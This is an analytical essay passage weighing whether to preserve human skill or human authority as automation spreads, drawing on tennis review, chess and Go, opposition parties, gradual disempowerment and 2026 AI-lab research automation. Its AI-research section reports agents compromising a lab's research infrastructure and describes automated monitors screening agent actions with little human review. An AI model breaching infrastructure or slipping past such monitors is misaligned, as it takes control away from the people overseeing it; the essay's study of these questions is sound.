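*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' accuracy with and without Hawk-Eye review, using data from 698 men's tennis matches between 2005 and 2009. The comparison was possible because some tournaments had used Hawk-Eye to record where balls landed before players could challenge calls. For balls within 10 centimetres of a line, the error rate before any correction was 1.1 percentage points lower with review. The difference could be due to chance,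 but there is no sign that officials became careless because a machine would catch their mistakes.

With Hawk-Eye review, the officials' mistakes shifted towards calling close balls "in". When a ball landed up to 2 centimetres outside the line, officials wrongly called it in about a quarter of the time without review, and 8.6 percentage points more often with it. When a ball landed just inside the line, they wrongly called it out 4.1 percentage points less often with review. Almog and colleagues think this is because an "out" call stops the rally. If Hawk-Eye overturns the call, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. The shift was smaller, and could have been due to chance, when the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review.

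This is some evidence against the claim that competence decays without authority, but the officials had kept much of their authority. Players challenged few calls, and most wrong calls stood. When players did challenge a call, the official also got quick, public feedback, which few professions have. The data don't identify individual officials, so average performance could have held up because weaker officials left. The study covers only the first three years of review.

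Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. An umpire calls each pitch, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can appeal to a tracking system. According to Almog and colleagues, Michopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that umpires' standards can shift within a game when the pressure from challenges is uneven, and Lee and colleagues (2026) found that umpires briefly adjust their calls on close pitches after a reversal. Both findings resemble the tennis result, but a first season can't show whether umpires will lose skill over a career. The risk is probably greater when the machine makes every call and the umpire only announces it, as baseball's minor leagues have tried. Cho (2024) examined whether baseball umpires' skill declines after automated assistance.

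In 2025 the men's tennis tour and Wimbledon replaced their line judges with automatic calls. Chair umpires have usually started out as line judges, so good ones may eventually become harder to recruit, even though the current umpires have kept their skills.

### Chess and Go

Chess and Go players are the best-known example of people staying good at something after machines became better at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, in 2016. People kept playing both games, and the professionals got better.

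In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues used a Go program stronger than any human to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves tended to be good. Choi and colleagues found that the gains were largest early in the game, where players can use moves they prepared with a program, so some of the improvement may come from memory more than judgment.

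The evidence for chess is less clear. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared moves from professional games since 1890 with a chess engine's choices and found that players had been improving for most of that time. The improvement began before players had engines, though engines may have sped it up.

These examples show that a skill can survive, and even improve, after machines overtake people at it, but not that it can survive the loss of authority. The players still choose every move and take the consequences, because the rules forbid them to consult a machine during a game. If engines chose the moves and players only moved the pieces, they would have little reason to study for twenty years.

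The machine has also become very useful for teaching. A player can find out minutes after a game which move was a mistake and what would have been better. Even so, Lee Sedol retired in 2019, partly because, he said, he could never be the best while an unbeatable machine existed.

### Parties waiting for office

Opposition parties are a harder case for the second claim, because they really have lost the right to govern. In Britain, the main opposition party appoints a shadow minister for most government departments. Shadow ministers question the real ones, study their department's subject and write the policies they would like to introduce. The state has paid the leader of the opposition a salary since 1937 and has helped to fund opposition parties' parliamentary work since 1975. Since 1964, opposition parties have been able to hold private talks with civil servants before an election.

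A party can evidently prepare a major decision well without having the authority to make it. When Labour won the 1997 election after 18 years in opposition, nobody in its new cabinet had served in a cabinet before. Five days later, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates, a plan his team had worked out in opposition.

But that is one success, and planning a reform is different from running a department. Shadow ministers don't manage thousands of civil servants, and they lack what Weber called official information. After many years out of office, a party may be good at criticising policies but poor at carrying them out.

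Opposition parties also fit Gailmard and Patty's model better than they seem to. The zealot in the model studies partly because he expects to have influence in the next term. A shadow minister has no authority today but has a reasonable chance of gaining it at the next election. This suggests narrowing the second claim to say that people stop learning when they no longer expect their judgment to matter.

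### What ordinary professions could copy

Competition keeps chess players sharp. They face opponents of similar strength, under rules that ban computer help, and everybody can see who won. A hospital that tests its radiologists without software could copy part of this by telling them how they compare with their colleagues. But it can't easily copy the audience. People pay to watch humans play chess and would lose interest if two programs took their place, whereas patients want the right diagnosis and mostly don't care who makes it.

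Status may be easier to provide. Tennis organisers rewarded good officials by assigning them to later rounds, and could keep doing so after Hawk-Eye was able to overrule their calls. A ministry could similarly give its most interesting cases, or the training of new staff, to officials who had shown they could judge tenders well unaided. This would work only if colleagues still respected the skill, and they might not if the software were plainly better.

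An opposition's prospect of office is the hardest thing to imitate, because people have to believe in it. British opposition parties have won power about once every ten years since 1945. An official who is meant to take over when the procurement software fails may never be needed, and she will soon realise it. Her ministry could instead put her in charge of contract awards for three months of every year, on fixed dates, so she knew she would have to decide. The ministry would have to accept any extra mistakes she made in those months.

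All of this is also easier for an elite than for a whole profession. Lee Sedol's retirement did little harm to Go, because plenty of ambitious players were ready to take his place. A country needs competent radiologists in small towns as well as famous hospitals, and most of them will never be among the best in their field.

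## Which to protect when both cannot be kept

A ministry that puts its procurement official in charge of contracts for three months a year preserves both her skill and her right to decide. In return, it has to pay salaries and accept any extra mistakes she makes. No government could do this for every task that software takes over, so governments will sometimes have to choose between keeping people competent and keeping them in charge.

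In a hypothetical health ministry, forty analysts used to draft the budget. Software now drafts a better one in an afternoon, and the ministry will pay for only one safeguard. It could keep the minister's right to reject the software's budget and let the analysts go. Or it could keep the analysts, who would draft a budget every year for practice, while a new law made the software's version binding. There are arguments for each option, for keeping both safeguards for only a few decisions, and for keeping neither.

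### Keep the right to decide

The case for putting authority first is simple:

1. Whoever holds the right to decide can order a lost skill rebuilt.
2. Whoever has only the skill can't order anyone to give the right back.
3. So if only one of them can survive, it should be the right to decide.

The American air traffic controllers' strike of 1981 supports the first premise. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 strikers. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike ran a reduced service while the government trained replacements. Rebuilding the workforce took years, but the government had the authority to order it.

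Congress's experience supports the second premise. A 1976 law let it end a president's national emergency by a vote of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled against such votes in 1983, so Congress has since had to use a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

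Rights are sometimes easier to recover. Federal judges regained much of their sentencing discretion in *Booker* because a higher court had the power to restore it. The second premise is most convincing when no one has authority over the new holder of the right.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection to the first premise. It distinguishes explicit ways of keeping institutions working in people's interests, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, from the implicit influence people have because economies and states can't function without their labour and thought. The paper argues that the explicit controls weaken once institutions stop needing people. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens want than one funded by taxes on those citizens, even if everybody could still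 vote.

This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and the winners can use their profits to influence governments. Kulveit and colleagues also predict "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. Our minister might order a new training course for analysts and find that nobody wants to take it.

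This argument has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, objects to their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Progress might be interrupted if millions of people lost their incomes, because AI companies could lose customers and governments that feared unrest might restrict AI long before voters became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues also note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, so the decline they expect had not shown up in that figure when they wrote.

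People can also keep political power after the economy stops needing their work. Most pensioners do no paid work, but governments hesitate to cut their pensions because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that a whole population without work would be in a different position. They may be right, but the claim is hard to test because nobody has ever seen such a population.

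Obedient AI would not solve the problem, because software that does exactly what its owner wants will help a company replace its staff if the company wants to. The minister's own software could do everything she asked while everyone else's made her less important.

The objection therefore matters more over decades than over the next few budgets. A minister with the right to reject a budget today can still use that right if she can tell when she should.

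### Keep the skill

That proviso is where the case for putting competence first begins:

1. The right to reject a bad budget is useful only to somebody who can recognise one.
2. Only competent people can recognise one.
3. People who can do the work can also take it back, because others need them.
4. So if only one of the two can survive, it should be the skill.

The second premise is roughly right, though a minister can make up for some lack of competence by demanding evidence she can check. The third is much weaker. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber argued that officials don't become powerful just because modern society can't do without them. Economies that ran on slave labour couldn't do without slaves either, and the slaves had no power. Skilled officials also don't necessarily use their position to resist. Weber observed that a civil service keeps running smoothly after an enemy has occupied the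 country, and that the enemy only needs to change the people at the top.

The air traffic controllers had rare skills and still lost their jobs. The health ministry's analysts would be in a weaker position, because nobody would need them while the software worked, and a strike would delay only a practice budget.

A defender of competence could reply that the analysts are a reserve and don't need bargaining power. Weber's account supports this, since he thought that chaos follows when a trained administration stops working and that people improvising in its place struggle to control it. If the software failed and parliament repealed the law that made its budget binding, forty people who could write another budget would be very useful. But this reply gives up the third premise, because the analysts' skill would do little to recover the right to decide, even if they could do the work again once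 somebody had recovered it.

Weber's remark about slaves also causes some trouble for Kulveit and colleagues. If being needed didn't give slaves a say, then votes and rights must owe a lot to other things, such as organisation and moral argument, and those might outlast the need for human labour. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, because their argument requires only that being needed is necessary for people to keep their influence, not that it is enough. They add that even the cruellest regimes have depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

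### Keep both for a short list of decisions

The ministry could compromise by keeping ten analysts and reserving a short list of decisions for the minister, such as closing a hospital, withdrawing a treatment from a whole group of patients, or responding to an epidemic. The software would decide everything else. This assumes that a few decisions do far more damage than the rest if they go wrong, that the damage is hard to undo, and that there are few enough of these decisions for people to stay in practice. The first two assumptions seem safe, but the third depends on how firmly the ministry resists adding to the list.

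IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes something similar for AI companies. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift resources to spreading the benefits of existing AI or making automated research safer.

If only a short list of decisions is reserved for humans, decisions left off the list can settle the ones on it. If the software stops paying to train midwives, a maternity ward may have no staff in six years, leaving the minister little real choice about whether to close it. Gradual disempowerment would happen largely through decisions that seem too small to put on the list.

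The ministry could respond by adding any small decision that would be hard to reverse later, and by watching totals such as the number of midwives in training. That would help, but somebody still has to see the connection between a training budget and a maternity ward six years later, and seeing such connections was a large part of the analysts' job.

### Keep neither

A car's airbag has a few hundredths of a second in which to inflate. No driver could approve it in time, and a rule that required her approval would kill people. The same reasoning could apply more widely:

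1. The purpose of a safety decision is to protect the people it affects.
2. For some of these decisions, a machine alone protects them better than a person does, with or without the machine's help.
3. Human control over those decisions therefore costs lives.
4. So people should give up that control, and needn't stay able to do the task.

The second premise is plausible, since doctors with an AI's help sometimes do worse than the AI would have done alone. Suppose software that dispatches ambulances gets 1 urgent call in 100 wrong, and dispatchers who can overrule it get 2 in 100 wrong. In a city with 50,000 urgent calls a year, letting dispatchers overrule the software leads to 500 extra mistakes. If one in 50 of those mistakes kills somebody, ten more people die each year. Keeping dispatchers in practice would be hard to justify to those people's families.

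But the city also has to know that the software is still better next year, after the roads have changed and the old dispatchers have left. A defender could reply that checking results takes less skill than dispatching ambulances. The city could count how many patients died before help arrived, and switch to another system if the number rose. But this check works badly for a health budget, whose effects may take decades to appear.

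No human decides whether to inflate an airbag during a crash, but people with both competence and authority set the rules beforehand. Engineers decide how violent a crash has to be before the bag inflates, and regulators can order a recall. Giving up both competence and authority is easy to defend for individual decisions, but much harder to defend for the rules behind them.

### Aims for people, means for machines

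This suggests dividing the work so that people choose the aims and limits while machines find the best means. Weber divided work between politicians and officials in much the same way. This works only if choosing the means doesn't also settle the aims, as it easily can in a health budget.

Suppose the minister tells the software to use the last £10 million to buy as many years of healthy life as possible. A new hospital unit would provide 1,200 healthy years, nearly all of them immediately. An anti-smoking programme would provide 3,000, but about 25 years from now. Health economists usually count a future year of health for less than a present one, and reduce its value by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting, called the discount rate. These illustrative figures show how the rate affects the result:

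| Discount rate | Value of the hospital unit | Value of the anti-smoking programme | What the software funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1,200 | 3,000 | The programme |
| **3.5%** | 1,200 | About 1,270 | The programme |
| **5%** | 1,200 | About 890 | The hospital unit |

The result changes at a discount rate of about 3.7%, just above the 3.5% that NICE, which advises England's health service on what to fund, normally uses. The rate determines how much today's patients count compared with people who would otherwise fall ill in the 2050s. The minister chose the aim, but whoever set the rate chose between these two groups. She may never hear about the rate, which looks like a technical setting.

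She also didn't say who should get the healthy years. If a healthy year costs twice as much to provide in remote villages as in cities, software that follows her instruction will close the village clinics. She could add a limit, such as that nobody should live more than an hour from a clinic, but she will probably think of it only when she sees the list of closures. People often work out what they want by seeing what they would have to give up for it, so they can't finish choosing their aims before anyone looks at ways to achieve them.

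Weber noticed that vague aims give power to whoever carries them out. Officials in his day claimed to serve "reasons of state", but the phrase was so unclear that in doubtful cases they interpreted it to serve their own interest in power. The company that supplies the budget software may also have an interest in how a vague aim is interpreted, if it sells hospital equipment.

The division can still work if the minister sees which settings would change the recommendation. The software could show that the hospital unit ranks first at any discount rate above 3.7%, and she could decide how much weight to give the 2050s without doing any calculations. Someone independent of the supplier would have to check that the list of settings was complete. So she can leave most of the means to the software, but her authority over the aims depends on a few people who understand budgets.

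### AI research in 2026

The companies that build AI now divide their own research in roughly this way. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), "People still set our research priorities", and they also judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the same post, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

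Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a figure that seems to point the other way. It rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the rating uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| **AL0** | Nothing |
| **AL3, "collaborates"** | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
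| **AL4, "leads"** | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises |
| **AL5** | The whole task, with no human involved |

More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none of it was at AL5. The definition of "leads" mainly concerns who does the work, not who has authority over it, so Claude could lead every task at Anthropic while people chose all the tasks. OpenAI's statement is about who sets priorities. Both companies could therefore be right, and we can't tell from the two claims which has handed over more.

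Both companies are also reporting on themselves. Anthropic based its index on Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Over six months, more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That is weak evidence about influence, because advice to drop a project might take one line while the project's code takes thousands.

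METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was the first detailed outside check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to the Indian Express' summary, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that humans remained in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

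Both companies say they are protecting human authority. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic sees itself on a path where people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. OpenAI has shown that its people can halt work. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

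A later restriction shows that limits can miss a broader aim. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its most capable model. Over the next week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power for training Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the lost computing power went to other models. The restriction may well have made Astra safer, which was its purpose, but it would have done very little to slow AI research as a whole.

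**Competence.** Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports from the company's stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September. The daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, so engineers can't be reading all of it as closely as they once read each other's. Claude also reviews code. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web) reports that human review had already become the bottleneck by the summer.

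Researchers may also be losing their advantage in judging what to do next. In Anthropic's own test, as reported by gentic.news, the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a step is a much narrower task than choosing which problems matter, but people who approve steps from a system that usually picks better steps than they would will find it hard to know when to refuse.

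One position is to **protect neither**, and Anthropic has largely adopted it already for single actions. About 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a human. Nobody could read a billion decisions, so people can only set the monitor's rules and test whether it works. The argument that automation saves lives is weaker here than for airbags, because most research can wait a day. But OpenAI argues that automated research could help make AI safe and build defences against dangerous systems, in which case long delays would do harm too.

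OpenAI's decisions to scale up, pause or release a system already amount to a short list of decisions for humans to keep. The difficulty is deciding who applies it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR was competent enough to disagree but had no authority to require any action in response.

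Few others can check who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in assessing the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, and Weber would have recognised it. If governments adopt thresholds like the ones IFP proposes, they will need an outside body that can see the evidence and act on it.

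### Which loss is easier to undo

The health minister would recover from the two losses in different ways. If the analysts leave but she can still reject the budget, she needs time to rebuild expertise. She can bring back retired analysts to teach, or borrow some from another country, without anyone's permission. If the analysts stay but the law makes the software's budget binding, she needs parliament's consent to change the law. Parliament might agree in an afternoon or never. The software's supplier and the patients who benefit from its budgets might lobby against her.

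Each loss also makes the other more likely. A minister without analysts will tend to approve whatever the software proposes, so she loses real authority as well. But she keeps the formal right to reject a budget, and can use it to start rebuilding. If analysts' budgets never take effect, the analysts will gradually leave, or the ministry will eventually end the exercise because it changes nothing. Then the skill is gone too, and nobody in the ministry has the right to take the decision back. By this argument, losing authority first is more dangerous than losing skill first.

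But the minister's advantage depends on noticing the problem in time. A skill can disappear unnoticed as analysts retire one by one and the software's budgets continue to look sensible, whereas Parliament takes away a right by passing a law, on a known date and usually after an argument. By the time a budget fails badly, the minister may still have the right to order a replacement but have nobody left who can teach people how to write one.

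That is a reason to protect the right to decide more firmly in law but to start spending on the skill sooner. Parliament could also make the software's budgets binding for only three years at a time, so that the power to decide would return to it automatically, though someone would still have to draft the fourth year's budget.
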